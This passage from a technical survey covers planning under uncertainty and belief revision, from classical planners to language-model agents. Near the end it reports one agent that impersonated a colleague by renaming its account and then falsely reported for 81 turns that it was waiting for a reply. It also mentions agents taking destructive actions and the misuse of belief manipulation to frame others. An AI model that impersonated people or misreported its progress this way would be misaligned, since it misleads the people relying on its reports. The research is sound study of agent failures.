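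The fifth question makes no difference to this plan. The plan works only if A and B are both false and C and D are not both true, so it works in 3 × 2 = 6 interpretations and fails in the other 26. This count gives every interpretation equal weight, even if the designer thinks some are much more likely than others.

Exact counting takes a lot of computation, so one version of DeFault counts only the answers that would each make the plan fail on their own, such as A and B. Weber and Bryce compared it with a version that ignored all the open questions. The version that counts found the more robust plan on 629 problems and the less robust one on 155, but it solved only 1,075 problems in total, compared with 1,751 for the other version.

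A program called Goalie executes DeFault's plans and learns from the results. If an action changes the state, it must have worked, so any possible precondition that was false at the time is not a real one. Goalie replans when it can infer that its next action will fail or that an earlier one did. With the cautious plans, it tended to replan less often and, on long tasks, to take fewer actions. But on harder problems, ignoring the open questions was sometimes up to ten times faster overall.

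Assumption-based planning lists the conditions a plan depends on, while DeFault measures how many ways the plan can fail. The listed conditions are more useful during execution because the agent can check them.

### Which beliefs the rest of the plan depends on

A planner can compute these conditions by *regression*, which means working backwards from the goal. Let the plan be a₁, …, aₙ, and let Cᵢ be the set of facts that must hold just before aᵢ for the rest of the plan to work. At the end, Cₙ₊₁ is the goal. For each earlier step,

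Cᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Cᵢ₊₁ \ add(aᵢ)).

In words, the agent needs the preconditions of aᵢ, plus everything it will need afterwards that aᵢ does not itself bring about. If aᵢ removes a fact in Cᵢ₊₁, the plan can't work. (This simple form applies when an action's effects do not depend on the state.)

Suppose the commuter also needs her key to get in, and believes it is in her bag. Regression gives these conditions:

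| Next action | What must be true for the rest of the plan to work |
|---|---|
| Walk to the near station | She is at the office, the subway is running, and the key is in her bag |
| Take the subway | She is at the near station, the subway is running, and the key is in her bag |
| Walk home and go in | She is at the far station, and the key is in her bag |
| None | She is at home |

After each observation, she revises her beliefs and checks the condition for her next action. Most of what she might learn doesn't affect it:

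| What she learns | At the office | At the near station | At the far station |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Her bicycle is repaired | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| The café near her home has closed | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| The subway has stopped running | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| The key is not in her bag | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

A strong plan requires the condition to hold in every world the agent considers possible, but a strong plausibility plan requires it only in the most plausible ones, as long as the agent can attempt every action and would notice a failure.

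Regression depends only on the actions and the goal. The agent's revision operator then determines whether she believes the resulting condition. For example, the office assistant's plan to try room B passes this belief check after lexicographic revision but not after natural revision.

Checking during execution whether the rest of a plan will still work dates back to STRIPS. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005) describes PLANEX, the program that carried out plans for the robot Shakey in the early 1970s. PLANEX stored a table of the conditions under which the rest of the plan would work from each action, and checked them from the end of the plan backwards. If the goal already held, it stopped. Otherwise it carried out the latest action from which the rest of the plan would work. If none of the conditions held, it replanned.

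This procedure can skip actions that a lucky event has made unnecessary. If a colleague drives the commuter to the far station, she can skip the first two actions. The procedure also repeats an action that has failed, which can go wrong if the model is mistaken. If the turnstile rejects her ticket and her model does not include tickets, she will keep trying to take the subway forever.

The condition also limits how much the agent has to explain. Fritz points out that if the agent should continue its current plan under either of two explanations for a surprise, it doesn't need to find out which is correct. If the platform is unusually empty, the commuter doesn't need to know whether it is a public holiday or everyone left work early, as long as the subway is running in both cases.

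A plan that passes the check still works, but it may no longer be the best one. The repaired bicycle might get her home sooner. Fritz found almost no work on monitoring whether a plan remained optimal. He also discusses a model by Craig Boutilier that treats monitoring as a decision problem, because checks take effort and sensors can be wrong. A condition that is false now may become true again before it is needed, so a driver who hears about a traffic jam on a road she will reach in three hours need not change her route yet.

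### Repairing the plan or starting again

When the check fails, the agent can repair the old plan or compute a new one. Suppose the commuter learns at the office that the subway has stopped. She could keep the first and last actions and take a bus between the two stations. If she plans from scratch, she may find a direct bus from outside the office.

Fritz reports that Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed in 1995 that repairing a plan is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch, even if only one fact in the goal or the initial state has changed. Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be even harder, and is NP-complete in some cases where a planner can find a new plan in polynomial time.

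In practice, repair is often faster. In 1990, Subbarao Kambhampati's program PRIAR repaired block-stacking plans 30% to 98% faster than it could produce new ones. It recorded why each action was in the plan, so it could add actions where support was missing and remove those that no longer served a purpose. Nebel and Koehler replied that all his test problems belonged to an easy class.

There may also be good reasons to keep most of a plan even when repair saves no computing time, for instance if other people have made arrangements around it. Fritz argues that a planner should explicitly weigh such reasons when comparing plans, instead of just preferring small changes. The commuter could then take the direct bus unless a friend is waiting for her at the far station.

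### When replanning comes too late

Suppose the commuter believes her house key is in her bag, but it is on her desk, and the office locks behind her for the night. Nothing she sees on the way home contradicts her belief. The check at her front door correctly detects that the plan no longer works, but by then she cannot get back into the office. If nobody else has a key, no plan will get her into her house tonight.

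Her plan was nevertheless a strong plausibility plan. That standard relies on replanning after a surprise, which works only if the agent can still achieve the goal when it notices the surprise.

The regressed condition shows what she should have checked before leaving. It mentions two uncertain facts, the subway and the key. She can act on her belief about the subway because she can still walk home if it is wrong. But she can't recover if she is wrong about the key, so she should look in her bag first, which takes a few seconds and replaces a belief with knowledge.

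A designer can build in this caution by requiring that after any irreversible action, some sequence of actions still reaches the goal from every world the agent considers possible, however implausible. Leaving without checking the bag breaks this rule because the agent can no longer reach the goal if the key is on the desk.

If the agent applies the rule strictly, it can prevent her from doing anything. The commuter can't rule out that a burst pipe has made her home uninhabitable, but she should still go home. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues mention a planner, CLG+, that instead assumes the agent will not end up in a dead end, and gives up only when a dead end is certain. To choose between these extremes, an agent has to consider both how likely a bad outcome is and how much harm it would do, as the lawyer did with her signed original.

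### Revising beliefs and intentions together

Because the commuter intends to take the subway, she believes she will be home by seven, and she asks a neighbour to bring over a parcel then. If she gives up the trip, she should also give up this belief, even though nobody has told her it is false.

In 2009 Yoav Shoham proposed storing an agent's intentions in a database alongside its beliefs and keeping the two consistent. An intention (a, t) means that the agent will perform action a at time t. An agent that intends an action must believe that the action's effects will follow. It need not believe that the preconditions will hold, but it must not believe that they will be false. The agent can therefore commit to a trip before working out how to pay for it.

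Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham turned this proposal into a logic in 2010. Their coherence condition is

◇ ⋀ pre(a)ₜ, for all intended pairs (a, t).

It requires at least one possible course of events in which the preconditions of all the intended actions hold at the right times.

van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions*, show that this is too permissive. A researcher in Luxembourg intends to go to a conference in New York in July and another in The Hague in August, but has money for only one. Consider the course of events in which she stays at home in July. She has enough money for New York in July, because she hasn't spent it, and enough for The Hague in August. Both preconditions hold, so the intentions count as coherent, although she can't carry out both.

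They fix this by giving each sequence of actions its own precondition. The intentions are coherent if the agent's beliefs allow a course of events in which pre(a₁, …, aₙ) holds, with some choice of actions to fill any gaps between the intended times. The researcher believes that pre(New York, The Hague) is false, so she has to drop one of the trips.

van Zee and Doder also separate two kinds of belief. *Strong beliefs* concern what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent decides to do, such as "I can afford only one trip". *Weak beliefs* include these and everything that follows once we add the agent's intentions:

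WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I}).

SB is the set of strong beliefs, I is the set of intentions, and Cn adds all logical consequences. "I will be in New York in July" is a weak belief. Based on it, the researcher may plan to visit a colleague there afterwards. If her flight is cancelled and she can't get there any other way, she has to drop the conference, then the belief that she will be in New York, and then the visit.

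Without this separation, an agent could abandon a plan because it assumes the plan will succeed. For example, an agent that intends to fly to New York believes that it will be there, so it could conclude that it does not need to fly and cancel the flight. Keeping the two kinds of belief separate prevents this, because the agent's reason for the trip is based on its strong beliefs, which the intention to travel cannot change.

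van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, set out postulates for revising both databases. The agent first revises its strong beliefs by the AGM postulates, without regard to its intentions, which rules out wishful thinking. It then revises its intentions under five conditions:

- The resulting intentions cohere with the strong beliefs.
- The agent adopts the new intention if it is coherent on its own, even if all the old ones have to go.
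- If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all.
- It adopts no other intentions.
- It drops no more intentions than necessary.

In their example, a household robot intends to buy food and then cook. It has enough money for food or cleaning equipment, but not both. Someone then tells it to buy the equipment at the time it meant to cook. It has to give up cooking because the times conflict, and buying food because it can't afford both purchases. Its strong beliefs are the same as before, but it no longer believes there will be food in the house.

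The coherence condition can have odd results because it requires only that some course of events be possible. If the robot could rob a bank between the two purchases, it could coherently intend to buy both food and equipment. If there were no other way to get the money, it would also come to believe that it will rob the bank. Van Zee and colleagues say that a designer who never wants this should leave robbing banks out of the robot's possible actions.

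The second postulate always gives priority to the latest instruction, whatever it displaces. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the agent has already decided to accept the instruction. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) takes the benefit of different intentions into account, so an important intention need not give way to a trivial new one.

An agent that revises its beliefs and intentions in separate steps can also lose an intention needlessly. Suppose someone intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and a friend invites her to the cinema at the time of the meal. If she considers both together, she drops the meal and keeps the dentist and the cinema. If she responds to the first before hearing the second, she may cancel the dentist to save the meal, and then give up the meal for the cinema.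 An agent that can wait for related news before cancelling anything is less likely to make this mistake.

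## Language-model agents that plan with incomplete information

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task in ordinary text, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next action. This loop doesn't require a list of the agent's beliefs or of what its plan depends on, so what counts as revising a belief is less clear than with the earlier planners.

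### Where the agent keeps its beliefs

Suppose a language-model agent has to send Maria the latest sales report. It finds a file named "sales-final" and plans to attach it. Then a colleague writes that the file is out of date.

Most of the agent's beliefs are in its text history, where revising a belief means adding more text. The colleague's message goes at the end, but the earlier line that calls the file the latest report is still there. Each time the model chooses an action, it has to work out from the whole text which line to rely on. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that two histories can justify the same beliefs and still lead to different actions because their wording or order differs. The AGM postulate of Extensionality rules out this sensitivity to wording.

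Withdrawn evidence is another difficulty. If the colleague writes "Ignore my last message, I was looking at the wrong folder", the agent should stop believing that the file is out of date, without concluding that it is current. This is called contraction in AGM theory, and *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines how models handle it. A text history has no operation for removing a belief, so the retraction is simply added after the original message.

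The model also has expectations from its training, for example that a file with "final" in its name is the latest version. The agent cannot revise such an expectation during the task, because using the model does not change its trained parameters. Text in the model's context can outweigh the expectation, but it returns in the next task.

A designer can instead give the agent a separate record of its beliefs, with entries such as "latest report: unknown", and the agent revises a belief by changing its entry. *EvoBelief* (2026) uses such a record for beliefs about how an environment works. The agent writes down hypotheses, tests them against later observations or in experiments, and turns the supported ones into rules. It revises, narrows or drops a rule when later evidence contradicts it.

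### Assuming the missing facts or finding them out

An agent that lacks some facts can guess them and plan all the way to the goal, or it can plan only as far as its observations allow. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls these strategies *aggressive* and *conservative*. An aggressive agent replans when the environment rejects one of its actions. A conservative agent aims for a nearby subgoal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends its plan when it gets there.

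They tested each strategy in two versions. In the direct version, the model wrote the actions itself. In the formal version, it described the problem in PDDL and a classical planner computed the plan. There were 100 problems in each of two simulated settings:

- **Coin Collector.** The agent has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. It knows which room has the coin, but not how the rooms connect.
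- **ALFWorld.** The agent has to move an object from one piece of furniture to another in a five-room home with 15 objects. It knows neither how the rooms connect nor where anything is.

In Coin Collector, some aggressive agents also received ten statistics, such as "86% of the time, room 2 is directly east of room 1". In ALFWorld, the objects were in realistic places, so the models could use common sense instead.

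The next table gives the Coin Collector results. Each cell contains the share of problems solved, the average number of failed attempts per problem and the average number of calls to the model. A failed attempt usually means the simulator rejected an action.

| Agent | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, conservative | 100%, 0.03, 4.2 | 100%, 0.09, 4.4 | 100%, 0.00, 4.5 |
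| Direct, aggressive | 99%, 3.10, 4.1 | 99%, 2.69, 3.7 | 100%, 2.61, 3.6 |
| Direct, aggressive, with statistics | 100%, 1.47, 2.5 | 100%, 1.51, 2.5 | 100%, 1.62, 2.6 |
| Formal, conservative | 99%, 1.59, 5.8 | 100%, 0.29, 4.9 | 76%, 0.32, 4.7 |
| Formal, aggressive | 99%, 3.11, 4.2 | 100%, 2.89, 3.9 | 75%, 2.88, 4.5 |
| Formal, aggressive, with statistics | 97%, 2.03, 3.1 | 99%, 2.11, 3.1 | 73%, 2.10, 3.6 |

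The aggressive and conservative agents solved about the same number of problems. Without statistics, the aggressive agents had far more failed attempts and usually saved few calls. With statistics, they needed around 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents, but still had more failed attempts.

This saving does not come from commitment alone, because the conservative agents never received the statistics. Huang and colleagues did not test an agent that uses the statistics only to decide which door to try first.

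The direct agents showed a similar trade-off on ALFWorld, but the formal agents had much more trouble there. Gemini-3-Flash attempted only ten of these problems because of cost.

| Agent | DeepSeek-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini-3-Flash (10 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, conservative | 100%, 1.33, 5.7 | 100%, 0.14, 5.9 | 100%, 1.5, 4.7 |
| Direct, aggressive | 98%, 2.83, 3.8 | 100%, 2.67, 3.7 | 100%, 4.0, 5.0 |
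| Formal, conservative | 63%, 11.58, 24.4 | 30%, 5.29, 18.3 | 100%, 5.7, 18.6 |
| Formal, aggressive | 75%, 10.65, 12.3 | 26%, 3.07, 6.2 | 90%, 6.1, 7.5 |

A conservative agent's plan resembles a strong plan for a subgoal, since it relies only on facts the agent was given or has observed. An aggressive agent does a kind of assumption-based planning, but without a separate list of assumptions to check as it acts. In the direct version, the agent never writes its assumptions down, and in the formal version, it mixes them with observed facts in one PDDL file. In a fifth of the aggressive planning rounds in Coin Collector, a move led to a different room from the one named in the plan. The program continued with the plan, and in nearly all these rounds the simulator rejected a later action.

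The formal agents treated the statistics nearly as facts. When given the statistics, they drew more of the unobserved connections in their PDDL files from them, especially from those with high percentages. Ordinary PDDL cannot express that a connection is 86% likely, so the model has to include it or leave it out. The guesses were often good, so the statistics reduced failures due to wrong assumptions by 42% to 46%.

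However, some errors show a failure to revise beliefs. Gemini-3-Flash contradicted connections that it had been given or had observed, doing so 0.79 times per problem with statistics and 0.47 times without. In some cases, it had already seen that a likely connection was absent but wrote it into the PDDL file again. DeepSeek-Flash had trouble with belief update, and nearly all its failures as a conservative formal agent happened because the PDDL file still gave the agent's old location after it had moved.

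Huang and colleagues also tried two mixed strategies. In the *fixed* strategy, the agent starts out aggressive and becomes conservative after a certain number of failures. With statistics, direct agents using this strategy had about 30% fewer failed attempts than purely aggressive ones, but made 10% to 16% more calls. The formal DeepSeek-Flash agent, however, had more failures with it than with either pure strategy. In the *free* strategy, the model chooses how to plan each time. Gemini-3-Flash behaved almost exactly like an aggressive agent under this strategy.

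Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning when the background information is reliable and failures are minor, and conservative planning when failures are serious or irreversible. Their experiments support the first recommendation better than the second. A rejected action in these simulators changes nothing, so the experiments count failures without measuring the harm an irreversible step could do. The statistics also came from the test problems, so they were exactly right. An agent that treats them as facts would presumably do worse with inaccurate ones, but nobody measured how much worse.

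### A belief graph for a kitchen

In *EGO2WORLD*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a test that keeps the agent's beliefs separate from the facts, which is necessary to distinguish a plan's validity from its success. They turned 101 videos of people cooking into simulated kitchens. The simulator stores the true state in a hidden *world graph* of objects, places and their relations. The agent plans from its own *belief graph*, and a task counts as done only if the world graph meets the goal.

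Each object in the belief graph has a location and properties, together with the source of the information, a degree of confidence and the time of the last observation. The agent updates the graph as follows:

- If it observes a change, it overwrites the old value and sets the confidence to 1.
- If an object is no longer where it was, it lowers the confidence but keeps the object, which may be elsewhere.
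- If an action fails, the simulator names the first precondition that was false. The agent replaces the belief behind it with a guess that fits, at lower confidence.

The agent replans after a failure. It also replans if it needs an object it has not observed for a certain number of steps, and it then looks for the object first. In one run, it tried to put a capsule in the coffee machine without knowing where the capsule was. The action failed, so it consulted a picture of the storage cabinet, found the capsule there, fetched it and made the coffee.

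Cheng and colleagues compared six models in this design. Each model completed a different part of the 299 tasks, so the table is not a ranking.

| Model | Tasks run | Tasks successful | Key actions completed | Replans per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 117 | 96.6% | 86.3% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 171 | 95.3% | 83.9% | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 171 | 90.1% | 80.3% | 0.61 |
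| GPT-5.5 | 171 | 89.5% | 75.9% | 0.56 |
| Qwen-Plus | 140 | 84.3% | 69.6% | 0.98 |
| GLM-5 | 183 | 77.3% | 50.8% | 0.28 |

They also report success rates of 43.5% for an agent that wrote its whole plan in advance, 64.1% for one that replanned from feedback without a belief graph, and 89.4% for one with belief memory. The last figure seems to come from a different set of tasks, so the comparison is weaker evidence for keeping an explicit record than it looks. The first two figures are 40 and 59 out of 92, but no whole number out of 92 gives 89.4%, whereas 42 out of 47 does. Cheng and colleagues used a 47-task subset elsewhere, with identical results for one of their memory agents.

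On that subset, a fairer comparison is between two agents that could both consult pictures of the kitchen, only one of which had lasting memory. The agent without memory succeeded in 43 tasks and the one with it in 42, but memory halved the number of times the agent had to look, from 3,028 to 1,496. When the agents did several tasks in a row without a reset, memory reduced the number of looks per task from 8.0 to about 3.5. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of memory on success.

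### A probability for every state

Chattopadhayay and Halder store the agent's beliefs outside the text, in a separate program called the Belief-State Engine. The program models the task as a partially observable Markov decision process and uses Bayes' rule to update the beliefs after every action and observation. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities, not the history, and chooses the next action, so the history's wording cannot influence it.

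They tested the engine with GPT-4o, a much older model than most others in this section, on the tiger problem with the usual parameters. Every episode started with one report of the tiger's location. One comparison agent received only the latest report, and the other kept a description of its beliefs in ordinary language.

| Agent | Correct door | Average further listens | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
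| Latest report only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Beliefs in ordinary language | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.06 |

Both comparison agents opened a door immediately after a single report, when opening loses on average. The second agent wrote down its beliefs in words but was no more careful than the first. The agent with explicit probabilities listened again before opening, about as often as the rule of waiting for a lead of two reports requires (1.7 times on average).

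The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate run, the same agent chose the correct door in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%), and the confidence intervals for the mean returns overlap. When Chattopadhayay and Halder switched off the part of the engine that learns from observations, the probabilities stayed at one half, and the agent kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes.

In a larger test, the agent had to find weak points in a simulated network of six machines, which gives 64 possible states. The agent with beliefs in ordinary language had the highest average return, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to compare the engine with six other agents, test ten variants and repeat the work with another model. Lack of money limited them to two comparison agents and three variants, all with GPT-4o.

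Like a plausibility ordering, the engine keeps every state as a possible fallback, but it also records how likely each one is. The kitchen agent's graph keeps only one current value for each property, so if that value turns out to be wrong, the agent has to guess. But the engine needs a correct model of the actions and sensors, which is easy to write for two doors and very hard for a real kitchen.

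Neither system checks a complete plan against the agent's beliefs before acting. The kitchen agent learns that a plan was invalid when a step fails, and the agent with the engine chooses one action at a time. Both agents have explicit beliefs, but no standard for deciding whether a plan is good enough to start, such as those used in strong planning or strong plausibility planning.

### Whether agents act on contradicting evidence

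*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although two observations had shown the mistake.

Researchers analysed 95 failed runs from public collections, mostly by teams of agents built with Magentic-One and AG2, using Claude to read and label each run. In 72% of the runs, the text contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error from the agents' state. Going back to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have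 followed again.

In successful runs, by contrast, agents corrected most of their wrong conclusions. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) covers ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In 119 successful runs, language-model agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 (76%). People corrected 11 of 15. The agents also recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal. One study selected failures and the other selected successes, so neither measures the rate for a typical run. Together they show that language-model agents can revise false beliefs during a task, but may not do so even when the text contains a contradiction.

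In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside an agent when it ignores an observation. They took 100 such cases from ALFWorld, for example an agent that sees a knife on a table but keeps searching for one. They added a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact to the agent's history and compared the model's scores for the two answers. Before the action, the model did not clearly favor either answer. After the action, but before seeing the result, it strongly favored the wrong one. The observation weakened this preference only slightly, so the agent went on to act on a false belief.

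When the researchers added a correct description of the situation, the agents corrected their beliefs and succeeded more often. This suggests that the agents could plan well enough once they had the right beliefs. Every case involved an agent that had ignored something, so the results do not show how common the problem is.

The proposed remedy makes the agent write down what it expects, compare that with what it sees, and rewrite a short summary of its beliefs. For the large model DeepSeek V3.2, using a standard method that alternates reasoning and acting, the success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose only from 47.6% to 49.8%. Small models gained more. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on example runs, rose from 20.1% to 33.6% on the same tasks, and Qwen2.5-3B rose from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory.

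### When the history itself is wrong

An agent can also read its history correctly and still have a false belief because the history is wrong. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications. They stopped an agent just after it changed a database, then independently varied whether the change was really there and whether the message the agent had received reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. The table gives the share of tasks they completed.

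| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

The agents did better when the message was true. An agent that always checked the database should do about equally well with either message, so these agents seem to have relied on the message, at least in part. The pattern was clear in six of the eight models tested. The others were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.6. (The failure message also stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may account for part of the effect.)

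A false report of failure can make an agent repeat an action and, for example, charge a customer twice. In tasks where the original change had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of cases after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

In a second test, a new agent took over a planning task after the first agent had entered a wrong value. A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the new agent's accuracy on the next entries from 51% to 66%. But when the researchers rewrote the history as if the first agent had entered the correct value, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. The rewritten history included the correct value, but also the false claim that it had already been entered. This matters for programs that shorten or tidy an agent's history, because deleting a mistake from the history does not correct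 it in the task itself.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that when a result contradicts what current agents believe, they often paraphrase it until it seems to agree. It proposes a separate component that stores explicit beliefs and revises them by AGM rules. That could help an agent notice a contradiction, but it would not solve the problem in AppWorld, where no contradiction appears until the agent looks at the database. Until then, the component would store the false message just as it would a true one. The agent also needs to treat such messages as soft information and check any that an important step depends on.

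A revised plan may work better even if it matches a human plan less closely. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans for tasks on websites with plans by people. After the agents had explored the site and replanned once, the share of steps that perfectly matched the human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL. But the agents completed more subgoals and succeeded more often, presumably because the new plans fitted what they had found on the site.

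### Tracking what others believe while acting

Many tests of whether models understand false beliefs, such as the Sally-Anne task, consist of questions about a story. An agent also has to use the answers when deciding what to do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-4 answer basic questions of this kind almost perfectly but often fail to apply the same knowledge in later decisions. Its case studies include agents whose poor grasp of what others knew or wanted contributed to destructive actions.

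Newer models seem to have narrowed this gap. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tests models in a team game where they must act on what each player knows. In some scenarios, somebody switches the contents of a container while the teammate is out of the room, so the teammate has a false belief about what is inside. In others, the model itself lacks up-to-date information and should ask the teammate. Recent models that answer without extended reasoning tracked the teammate's beliefs at human level but failed to recognise when they themselves did not know something. An agent needs this second ability to decide when to look again before carrying out a plan.

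*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether an agent can bring about particular beliefs in other characters by sending them to different rooms, which controls what they see. The agent is not allowed to simply persuade them. This is the same type of epistemic planning problem as getting Sally to believe that the marble is in the box. An agent could misuse this skill to frame another agent by arranging what people find.

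Some of the formal tools for such problems are already used with language models. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) presents PDDL-MIND, in which a model translates a story into PDDL actions. A checking program carries out only the actions whose preconditions hold, and the model uses the resulting sequence of states to answer questions about the characters' beliefs. The program guarantees that the facts follow from the translated actions, but the model still has to translate the story correctly and work out who saw what and what each character would believe after a surprise.
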